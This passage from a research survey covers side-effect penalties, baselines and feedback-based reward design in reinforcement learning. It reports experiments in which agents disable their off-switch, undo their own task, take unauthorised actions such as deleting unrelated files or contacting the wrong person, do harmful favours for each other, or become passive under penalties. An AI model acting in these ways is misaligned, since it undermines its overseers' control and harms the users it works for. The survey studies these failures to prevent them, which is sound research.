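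*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, also treats the true reward as an unknown random quantity and the proxy as an approximation of it. It assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward, whereas inverse reward design gets all its information from the proxy's dependence on the environment in which the designer tested it. To use that information, an agent needs a record of where the testing took place. For a reward model fitted to many thousands of human judgements, such a record is much harder to write down than a map of dirt and grass.

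## Limiting and reporting side effects (2018 to 2026)

An agent can avoid some damage without inferring the true reward, if it loses points for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Such an impact penalty needs no list of vases, sockets and walls. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split its design into two choices: a baseline state s′ to compare with the agent's current state s, and a measure d of how far s deviates from s′. At each step the agent then receives

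r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the proxy reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty's weight matters because some tasks need irreversible changes. A robot can usually go around a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. The penalty should be large enough to outweigh the few steps the robot saves by walking into the vase, but smaller than the value of the omelette.

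### Measuring lost options

The simplest measure is whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Suppose a robot has to move a box off the middle square of a 3 × 3 room, and it can push the box but not pull it. Once the box is against a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, and once it is in a corner, the robot can't move it at all. Every way of doing the task is irreversible, so the penalty is at its maximum of 1 wherever the box ends up, and the robot has no reason to avoid the corner. For the same reason, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

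Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all states. Let reach(x, y) be the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states y. A state of the room is a position for the box and a position for the robot, which makes 9 × 8 = 72 states. With γ = 1 and the starting state as the baseline, the penalties are as follows.

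| Where the box is | Squares it can still occupy | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 9 | 72 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 3 | 24 | 48/72 = 0.67 |
| In a corner | 1 | 8 | 64/72 = 0.89 |

Suppose the proxy gives 2 more points when the box ends up in a corner. If the robot receives the penalty once, at the end, leaving the box in the corner rather than against the wall adds 2/9 of β to the penalty, so the robot leaves it against the wall only if β is above 9.

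Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue those other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most auxiliary reward i the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

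R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ is again a weight. The idea is that goals overlap. Spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and the unknown true reward is probably among the goals it harms.

Suppose that in the small room, each of nine auxiliary rewards gives 1 for getting the box to a different square. Pushing the box from the middle to a wall puts six of the nine rewards out of reach, and pushing it on into a corner puts two of the remaining three out of reach. Each push incurs a penalty of two thirds of λ, because the formula divides by the auxiliary reward the robot could still obtain before that push.

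Because of the vertical bars, the penalty applies equally to gains and losses in ability. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent about to be shut down could achieve more by disabling its off-switch than by doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that the penalty also applies to useful changes.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter: we may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. They add a bonus for ending the current task in a state s from which other tasks remain possible:

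β · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from s. Before the current task ends, the agent gets the bonus at each step, multiplied by 1 − γ. If every state of the room is equally likely to be the next goal and γ is close to 1, the bonus is about β/3 with a box against the wall and about β/9 with a box in the corner. The difference is 2/9 of β, the same as with relative reachability.

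### What the baseline makes the agent do

A side-effect penalty compares the current state with a baseline, which should separate what the agent did from what would have happened anyway. The starting state is the obvious baseline, but using it can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. In a simulated restaurant from the 2018 paper, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be reached again, so an agent penalized for lost options takes the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

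Comparing with a world in which the agent had done nothing since the start removes that incentive, because the customer eats the sushi there too, but it creates a different one. In another test, the agent earns reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every step in which the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

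Turner and colleagues compared acting with doing nothing for the latest step only, so that the agent is penalized for each change only once. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this stepwise baseline for the same reason. By itself, the baseline misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact after that step. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is not penalized. The usual correction is to simulate two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, and compare them.

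An example in the 2020 paper shows that this correction also has a gap. An agent must open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase counts as the default outcome, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door.

| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase rescued from the belt | Door that lets in the wind |
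|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Leaves the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Doing nothing from the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back | Closes the door |
| Doing nothing for the latest step | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both undo a consequence of the agent's earlier actions. We want the agent to undo the draught but not the rescue because the rescue was the point of the task, and no baseline contains that information.

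In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended using as the baseline an imaginary reference agent that does nothing from the start of the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once the reference agent could have finished it too. If the two agents need n and n′ steps, the credit is γ^max(n, n′). The reference agent cannot complete a task that involves the eaten sushi, so the real agent gets no credit for protecting the sushi. They proved that this gives the agent no incentive to interfere in deterministic environments. Their experiments did not include the vase on the belt, where the same baseline had failed in 2018.

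Even "doing nothing" needs a definition. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill the coffee all over the seats anyway, so a driving agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Following the road would be a better default, but then somebody has to specify a default for each kind of task.

### Experiments in gridworlds and SafeLife

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes in each gridworld and scored them from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best. In a box-pushing world where the shortest route jams the box into a corner, the return-to-baseline measure scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. However, they chose β from eight values by checking which gave the best true performance, which the agent never saw and no designer has in deployment. In 2020 they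 instead used the largest β that still let the agent do its task, a choice that requires only the proxy reward.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary rewards, though five rewards were enough in the box-pushing gridworld. The full version of the method got the best outcome in all five gridworlds. An agent using relative reachability failed the off-switch test and put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. A model-free version of Turner's method disabled the off-switch because it could not simulate the delayed shutdown. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every auxiliary goal. The resulting penalty equaled λ, which exceeded the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

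The future-task experiments included puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by jamming boxes against walls. With three coins and three boxes, an agent with no penalty and an agent with a bonus for reversibility both caused 3 side effects per episode. The bonus didn't help because collecting a coin is already irreversible. The exact future-task method ran out of memory, but a neural-network approximation reduced the average to 1.04.

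*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved the experiments to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow, die and collide. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green cells that don't affect the reward. Because random auxiliary rewards would have been too hard to learn there, the researchers had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward.

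On one building task, the agent caused 28% of the side effects that the same learning algorithm caused without a penalty. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63% and also earned less reward. On a task of removing cells, it still caused three quarters of them. On the most chaotic task, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward that the algorithm earned without a penalty. An agent with a cruder penalty, on any change from the starting state, caused fewer side effects in two of the static tasks but usually earned no reward in the chaotic one.

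These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but Turner and colleagues measured them in the same eight layouts on which each agent had trained. In a separate sweep, side effects tended to rise with the number of training layouts. Some settings still reduced side effects substantially when every episode used a new layout. The method can therefore work in unfamiliar layouts, but its safety there is less well established than the headline figures suggest.

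### Asking people which effects matter

An impact penalty weights all lost options equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning a weight for each state from human feedback, and other researchers ask people about side effects directly.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) begin with a list of features of the environment, some of which the agent may change freely. As Krakovna and colleagues describe the method, the agent asks its supervisor whether it may change others. It uses the minimax-regret rule to choose the question that leaves the smallest regret in the worst case.

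Suppose a robot knows that a 20-step route is acceptable, but not whether it may take an 8-step route over a carpet or a 12-step route that moves a box. Its regret is the number of extra steps it takes compared with the shortest acceptable route. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the answer is "no" but moving the box would have been fine. It then walks 20 steps instead of 12, a regret of 8. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the answer is "no" but the carpet would have been fine, a regret of 12. So it asks about the carpet. If the answer is "yes", it takes the 8-step route. If the answer is "no", only the box is still worth asking about, so the robot needs at most two answers, however many other objects the room contains.

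This works only if the harmful feature is on the list. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein studied side effects that are hard to identify at design time and that someone has to notice once the robot is at work. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) builds on that work. The robot knows enough to do its task and initially assumes that all its actions are harmless. It learns a separate penalty from feedback and plans with a weighted sum of the task reward and the penalty. Earlier methods chose the states to query at random or along the shortest route, and used a single feedback format throughout.

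Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose the format. It can show a person an action and ask for approval, ask which of two actions is safer, request a demonstration, act under supervision until the person corrects it, or track where the person looks. Approvals and corrections also come in versions in which the person says whether the harm is mild or severe. A classifier turns the answers into penalties of 0, 5 or 10 and extends them to states nobody has judged. To pick a format f, the robot maximises

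ψ(f) / (V(f) · C(f)) + √(log t / n(f)),

where ψ is the chance that the person will answer in that format, C is the effort it costs them, t is the round and n is how often the robot has received that format. V is the mismatch that remains between the answers and the learned model. (The paper calls V information gain and speaks of maximising it, but the formula favours a small V.) The square root gives neglected formats a turn. The robot asks more questions in groups of similar states where its predictions have been wrong.

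Across four simulated domains, this method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less, with the same number of answers. When only one feedback format was used, corrections needed the fewest answers and approvals needed many more, but corrections require someone to watch constantly. In the vase domain, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 to 63, compared with 54 for an agent that knew the true penalty. Anand and Saisubramanian nevertheless conclude that their method does not affect the task much. A program simulated the answers in three of the domains, and the fourth used recordings of human players.

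Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask the evaluator for less detail. The evaluator watches a trajectory and labels each segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and safe otherwise. The agent uses these labels to learn a cost of 0 or 1 for every state-action pair, then maximises its reward while keeping the total cost below a limit.

It is hard to tell which step made a segment unsafe. In principle, the chance that a segment is safe is the product of the chances that each of its steps is safe. For 500 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, that product is under 1%, and training on such small numbers is unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment. The estimated chance that a step is safe is then the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments. A harmless square beside a hazard might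 appear in 5 safe segments and 20 unsafe ones, so the agent estimates a 20% chance that it is safe and avoids it.

These mistakes are all overcautious. If the labels are correct, a segment labelled safe contains no unsafe steps, so any policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. The proof assumes that every state occurs in the labelled data, but this can easily fail to hold in a new environment.

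To save labels, the system shows the evaluator only trajectories with enough new states. In seven tasks, one label covered a whole run, and the evaluator judged between about 650 and 4,200 runs. Tasks with small obstacles or traffic needed a label for every step. The most demanding took about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps, or nearly 8 million labels. A script stood in for the human evaluator, who could not have supplied that many. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the agent reached about 80% or more of the reward of the best agent that knew the true cost. The learned cost also transferred from a simple simulated robot to a four-legged one facing the same task and hazards. The four-legged robot broke the rules in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for a robot trained on the true cost.

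### Which effects each method can handle

Which method can prevent a side effect depends on whether the effect is reversible, whether it is severe or merely unwanted, and whether the agent can represent it.

| Side effect | Impact penalties | Permission queries | Safe-or-unsafe labels | Labels with severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible but unwanted | Weakly or not at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
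| Severe as opposed to mild | Only if it removes more options | No | No | Yes |
| Absent from the agent's picture of the world | No | No | No | No |

With γ = 1, relative reachability does not penalize any effect the agent could reverse, even if it never does. With a lower γ, the penalty grows with the time a reversal would take. A robot that tracks mud over a floor it could mop would receive a small penalty, while a person could label the mud unsafe. Reversibility also differs from severity. Breaking a cheap cup is permanent but usually trivial, and a penalty that counts lost states would be the same for the cup as for a grave loss that removes the same number of states.

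The last row is the most serious. If a robot's state records only its own position, a room with a broken vase and a room with an intact one are the same state, so no formula based on that state can reflect the difference. Feedback doesn't help, because the robot would receive contradictory labels for the same state. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot began without knowing that breaking vases was bad, but its state already recorded whether a vase and a carpet were present. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agent didn't need the relevant objects listed in advance, but it could observe the green cells.

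### Side effects of agents that use software tools

By 2026 researchers were measuring side effects in language models that act through email, calendars and command lines. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. A program checked the record of each run to see whether the agent had reached the goal and whether its actions were authorised. Unauthorised side effects, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person, occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. Among models that completed their tasks about equally often, the rate differed by a factor of 4.7. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the equivalent in coding agents "harmful success", as when an agent does what the user asked but also deletes unrelated files. The user may see the finished task and assume that nothing went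 wrong.

Counting lost options is a poor guide here, because a sent email is irreversible whether it went to the right person or the wrong one. The two cases differ in what the user authorised. The high rate on ambiguous requests suggests that asking the user first, much as Zhang, Durfee and Singh propose, would often help more than a penalty.

Penalties are still used, and they still tend to make agents passive, as they did in the gridworlds. *RLVP* (2026) found that training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome drove task success to zero in every run. It recommends penalising harmful actions but never omissions, and giving credit for following a rule as well as a penalty for breaking it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of absent teams. Penalising harmful favours made the agents safer, but partly because they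 cooperated less. Automatically reporting errors caused by earlier edits reduced harmful favours while the agents continued to help each other. The rate of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 25.5% when the report listed all the recently edited files, and to 20.7% when it identified the code responsible.

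## Asking the designer better questions (2018 to 2021)

A robot that asks permission before it moves a box uses a person's answer to fill a gap in its reward. Designers can use the same idea earlier, while they are still writing the reward. Inverse reward design interprets a finished reward but doesn't change the trial and error that produced it. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to improve that trial and error by changing what the designer judges in each round.

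### A separate reward for each environment

Tuning one reward for several environments is frustrating, because a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and the system combines them. It treats each reward w̃ᵢ as evidence about the true weights w*, using the likelihood from inverse reward design, and multiplies the evidence together:

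P(w* | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ, M₁, …, Mₙ) ∝ P(w*) · Π P(w̃ᵢ | w*, Mᵢ).

The product assumes that the designer writes each reward with only that environment Mᵢ in mind and doesn't look back at the others.

In the delivery robot example, the true grass weight is −50 and the robot loses 1 point for every step. In each of three yards, the straight route takes 6 steps, 4 of them on grass. The yards differ in the length of the paved route.

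| Paved route | Grass weight she writes | Route the robot takes | What this implies about the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | −3 | Paved | Below −1 |
| 30 steps | −10 | Paved | Below −6 |
| 250 steps | −2 | Straight | Above −61 |

The robot does what she wants in all three yards, although she wrote three different weights. The system uses the behaviour each reward produced rather than averaging the weights, because the average, −5, would make the robot cross the lawn in the second yard. If the designer makes no errors, that behaviour rules out all weights except those between −61 and −6, and any of those gives the right route in every yard.

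In a new environment, the system plans with the average of the remaining candidates. Ratner and colleagues chose the average for its simplicity and note that it ignores uncertainty, so the robot has no protection against terrain that none of the yards contained.

In a test of the method, 30 recruits from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, used sliders to set reward weights for five grid maps, once for each map separately and once for all five together. Another 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, one each for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time than writing one for all of them, and led to 70% less regret in held-out environments. People also rated it 85% higher for ease of use.

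Some of that gain could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, so the researchers applied the same inference to the single reward that people had written for all the environments. Writing a separate reward for each environment still led to less regret.

In follow-up experiments on grid maps, the advantage of designing separate rewards was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five relevant terrains. With only two terrains the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five the designer had to set every weight anyway, so the two methods performed about the same. Separate rewards saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

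Ratner and colleagues also measured how many rewards would produce the right route on each map. People finished faster on maps where many rewards worked, but the rewards they wrote there led to more regret on new maps. The 10-step yard is easy because many rewards work there, so a correct answer reveals little about the true weight. Designers who pick test environments for convenience will tend to pick uninformative ones.

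Participants in the studies didn't have to decide what they wanted, which is a hard part of designing a reward. They saw the route that the true reward produces and had to find weights that reproduced it. The researchers did this to stop differences in taste from affecting the results.

### Comparing two poor options

*Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, gives an example of how a reward function can produce perfect results in training and still leave out a preference. Alice is designing an agent that books flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward considers only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight. She realises that a $7 nonstop flight would be better, so she adds a penalty for layovers. The agent now picks the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten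 to penalise overnight flights, because in training the agent never picked one that she would have rejected just for being overnight. The next time it books, it buys a cheap overnight ticket that she doesn't want.

Inverse reward design can't recover the missing preference. Alice's final reward is evidence only that the $7 flight was the best one available, which is true whether or not she minds flying at night.

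Active inverse reward design has the designer choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One leads the agent to the $6 overnight flight, and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would rather have the $7 flight than either, but of these two she prefers the $8 one. If the two flights are otherwise alike, avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. The system has learned about a penalty she forgot to write, without needing a new training environment.

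Asking only for the best option wastes information. A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of five reward functions has five possible answers. If she compares them in pairs, she can reveal her complete ranking, which is one of 120 possible rankings.

### Choosing a question by its expected information

A system could ask about any pair of rewards, and most pairs would teach it nothing. Mindermann and colleagues choose the query with the highest expected information gain. For a query q, a possible answer a and the earlier answers D, this is

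I(q) = H[a | q, D] − E(H[a | q, r*]),

where the expectation E is over true rewards r* drawn from the current posterior. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two possible answers it is 1 bit if they are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The first term is therefore the system's uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The second is how uncertain she would be herself, given what she wants.

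Suppose the system assigns probability 1/2 to Alice not minding an overnight flight and 1/2 to her minding it as much as paying $4 more. Her choices follow the exponential model with β = 1, and the flights differ only as shown.

| Choice offered | System's uncertainty | Alice's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 overnight or $8 daytime | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| $6 daytime or $8 daytime | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 |
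| Two identical flights | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The system can't predict her answer about the identical flights, but only because she would be guessing. Subtracting her own uncertainty removes such questions.

Volume removal, an older criterion, lacks this protection. It picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a question offering identical trajectories scores highest on this criterion. They concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stopped at a lower-scoring one. Even when the options differ, they can be too similar for the question to be useful. In their example, a robot that could reach for a plate at any speed up to 10 metres per second asks whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

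Bıyık and colleagues then compared the criteria in studies with 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, without knowing which criterion had chosen them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. They also compared the final behaviour in the two simulated tasks, and preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. The researchers also derived a rule for when to stop asking. The robot subtracts a penalty for asking each question from that question's information gain, and stops when even the best question has a negative value.

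The calculation needs a model of how the person answers. If Alice is worse at comparing flights than the model assumes, the system will overestimate how much it can learn from her.

### Flights, hot objects and simulated answers

Mindermann and colleagues tried two kinds of query. In a discrete query, the designer picks from a short list of reward functions. In a feature query, she sets the weights of one or a few features, while the system fixes the others at informative values. She can then move a slider and see how the behaviour changes, without settling every trade-off at once.

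A pool of 100 rewards contains about 75 million different lists of five, so the system builds a list one reward at a time instead of searching all of them for the best one. This takes a few hundred evaluations, and in the tests it worked as well as taking the best of 10,000 random lists. The system also computes the behaviour for each reward in the pool beforehand, so the designer doesn't have to wait for it to plan.

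One of the two test domains was a flight-booking task with 100 flights, each described by 20 features. The other was a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, where the agent had to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. In most experiments the system started with a million candidate true rewards. It asked 20 queries about a single training environment, and the researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments.

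Short lists led to less regret than plain inverse reward design after as few as five queries. This comparison used random lists, so it measures the benefit of comparing poor options, not of choosing the lists well. It was also limited to 10,000 candidate rewards to make exact inverse reward design feasible. Longer lists did better on the first query because they quickly identify the best behaviour in training, but short lists overtook them once the remaining uncertainty was about the alternatives to that behaviour. In a separate comparison with lists of five, carefully chosen queries did much better than random ones, especially in later rounds.

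In another experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features. The designer still answered questions about simple linear rewards, and the system could infer the more complicated reward from the behaviour she chose. But when the system wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its uncertainty fell almost to zero while its regret in new environments was still high. Low uncertainty therefore doesn't prove that the system has found the right reward, since it may only have ruled out the alternatives it considered.

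All the answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. The program made random errors, and the inference used the correct error rate. The researchers assumed that people choose from long lists as accurately as from short ones, an assumption they call unrealistic. The results show that the method can learn from such answers, but the experiments did not test whether a person like Alice could give them.

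In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) later ran the method on a 12 × 12 grid with simulated answers. Regret approached zero after about 50 queries, but the system never fully recovered the true reward, because one environment often didn't reveal the effect of every feature. When the simulated designer answered the same query separately in several environments, the system recovered the reward exactly. The fastest version needed one query, answered in ten environments. Liampas also tried to save effort by asking for one overall answer per group of environments, but this failed because a reward can be the best on the list in one environment and the worst in another.

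### Letting the system choose the environment

Alice's flights happened to include the two that revealed her preference. No comparison would help if the training environment lacked the relevant feature, for example if a yard had no lawn. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, by He and Dragan, the system therefore chooses the environment, and the designer writes rewards as usual.

Ideally, the system would choose a set of environments 𝓜 that maximises

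E_M E_w [R(ξ(w, M); w*)].

Here M is a deployment environment, w is drawn from the system's belief after the designer has worked on 𝓜, and ξ(w, M) is the best trajectory for w in M. R scores that trajectory by the true weights w*. Nobody can calculate this during development, because the true weights and the deployment environments are both unknown. He and Dragan replace it with a goal that the system can pursue, which is to find out w* as quickly as possible. If it knew w* exactly, it would have no regret anywhere. The value of showing the designer an environment M is then the expected fall in entropy,

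f(M) = H[w | answers so far] − E(H[w | answers so far, and her answer in M]).

This is again information gain, but the system now uses it to choose an environment instead of a list of rewards. To save computation, it assumes the designer will answer with the true weights. It looks only one question ahead.

Once she has answered with a reward w̃, the system updates its belief:

P_new(w) ∝ P_old(w) · P(w̃ | w, environments she considered).

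In the independent mode, the designer writes a reward for only the newest environment, as in divide and conquer. In the joint mode, she revises one reward until it works in all the environments so far. The update for the joint mode treats each revision as independent of earlier ones, which it isn't. It also counts the old environments again in every round, so by the fourth round the first environment has been counted four times. This could make the system more confident than the evidence justifies.

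A full cycle in the driving experiments went as follows:

1. The designer writes a reward for the starting environment.
2. The system represents its belief by 500 sets of weights. It scores each by how well it explains her reward, then draws a new sample in which the better-scoring sets appear more often.
3. It picks 64 environments at random from a large development pool.
4. For each of the 64, it plans a trajectory for every set of weights and estimates the information gain.
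5. It shows the designer the environment with the highest gain. She revises her reward or writes a new one, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The system tends to find failures even though it never searches for them directly. In an informative environment, plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, so the current reward has a good chance of being wrong there. Suppose the remaining candidates for the grass weight are −3 and −50. The straight route again takes 6 steps, 4 of them on grass.

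| Paved route | With a weight of −3 | With a weight of −50 | What her answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | Paved | Paved | Nothing |
| 30 steps | Straight | Paved | Which weight is right |
| 250 steps | Straight | Straight | Nothing |

The most extreme yard, with its 250-step detour, is as useless as the easiest one. A designer looking for a tough test might well pick it and learn nothing.

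### Crowded roads and near misses

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, with two other cars and two traffic cones in the way. The reward had six features, such as speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. The development pool contained about 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones, too many for anyone to check. A separate set of 91,000 arrangements, in which the other cars started in a narrower range around the autonomous one, represented deployment.

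They compared the method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the hardest ones, where difficulty was scored by how close the cars and cones were to the autonomous car. With simulated designers, choosing by information gain led to lower regret in deployment than either alternative, in both modes. The current rewards also did worst, relative to their average performance, in the environments this method proposed. Some of these had low difficulty scores, including the nearly empty road on which the car crashed. Choosing by difficulty kept producing similar crowded scenes, which the reward probably already handled because of earlier revisions.

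Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' institution, then designed rewards for the way they wanted the car to drive. They completed four rounds with each of the three methods. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted the car's violations of seven rules, including rules against collisions, speeding, leaving the road and harsh control. Rewards designed with the most informative environments led to the fewest violations. The experts' ratings also indicated that this method was better than the difficulty score at finding environments where their current reward produced bad driving.

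Searching for environments in which the car breaks the rules, which He and Dragan describe as common in industry, would have overlooked several of the environments that the experts rated as the worst failures. The car broke no rule in these, but in some it narrowly missed another vehicle. Such a search would also overlook tailgating, which wouldn't count as a violation.

This finding also weakens the main result of the expert study, which relies on the same seven rules. A reward with few violations may still produce near misses, and the experiment did not independently measure how much the experts would have liked the final driving in deployment.

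### How well designers judge behaviour

These methods ask the designer to judge behaviour in one situation, instead of the harder task of writing weights that work everywhere. This helps only if the judgement is sound. If a designer watches an animation of a car passing close to a cyclist and thinks it looks fine, the system will treat this as evidence that the gap is acceptable, and its next questions may be about something else.

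There is some evidence that judging behaviour is easier than judging formulas. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions for a task based on Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty animal. In one condition the practitioners saw only the reward functions, and in another they also saw a score that compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking implied by the reward. The score is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are reversed. With the score, the practitioners were 41% more successful at choosing rewards that trained good policies. The study was small and the task simple, but even people who worked with reinforcement learning misjudged rewards when they had only the formulas. Liampas likewise expects that people would need to see the resulting trajectories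 to answer his queries.

The inference also depends on the assumed pattern of human error. In simulations, He and Dragan made the designer at least ten times less reliable than the inference assumed, and their method still outperformed the alternatives. But the simulated errors were random. People who regularly underestimate a danger make the same mistake in every round, so asking more questions won't average it out.

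Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much such errors matter when a system infers a reward from demonstrations. The worst case is bad. In tasks with continuous actions, a person can differ very slightly from the assumed model, at exactly the wrong points, and the squared error in the inferred weights will exceed half of its largest possible value. But this requires an artificial pattern of errors. If the probability of each choice varies smoothly enough with the weights, they prove that

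E‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where ŵ is the inferred set of weights, D is the average divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions, and c is a constant from the smoothness condition. A better model of the person then guarantees a smaller bound on the error. Experiments with simulated biases and real demonstrations supported this more hopeful result, although the condition fails even in one simple navigation problem.

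The bound limits the error in the weights but not the harm the agent can do. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly amplify a small error in the reward, so no one can guarantee performance without knowing something about where the agent will act.

### The cost of planning

Like inverse reward design, every method here requires a lot of planning. With 500 sets of weights and 64 environments, He and Dragan had to solve 32,000 planning problems for each question. Their simulated car was simple enough that they could plan hundreds of trajectories at once, so choosing an environment took about four minutes. Planning one trajectory at a time, at the speed they report, would have taken about three and a half hours. They acknowledge that the method would be impractical if each plan required training a new policy by reinforcement learning.

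Later work has reduced the number of plans but not removed the problem. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the system designs an environment and selects two trajectories in it for a person to compare. It plans only for a small, varied selection of candidate weights. It also fits a statistical model to the environments it has already evaluated and uses that model to choose which ones to evaluate next. In simulations and a user study, the method learned rewards more accurately than earlier methods. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), lists the time needed to train a policy for each sampled reward as a limitation.

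### What the development pool leaves out

The system can only propose environments that it can generate or has stored. He and Dragan say their method works best when the development pool is vast and includes everything that can happen in deployment. Otherwise the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their own test was mild, because the deployment roads had the same number of cars and cones as the development roads, arranged more tightly, and had no rain, cyclists or roadworks.

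A forgotten feature is even harder to catch, because the search can't look for it. Suppose the pool includes yards with puddles, but none of the candidate rewards has a weight for water. All the candidates then score a puddle like any other square, so its presence adds nothing to the information gain. The designer will see a puddle only if the system proposes a yard with one for another reason. If she notices the robot driving through it, she can add the feature, and He and Dragan's method then recalculates its belief from all her earlier rewards with the extra weight included. Those rewards will provide little information about puddles if the earlier yards were dry, but the system can then look for yards that have them.

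Even a feature that is on the list can remain unresolved if no environment in the pool tests it. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for a system that chooses where an expert gives demonstrations. Their bound on the regret in a new environment includes a term that no number of demonstrations from the available environments can reduce.

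## Measuring how badly designed rewards transfer (2022 to 2023)

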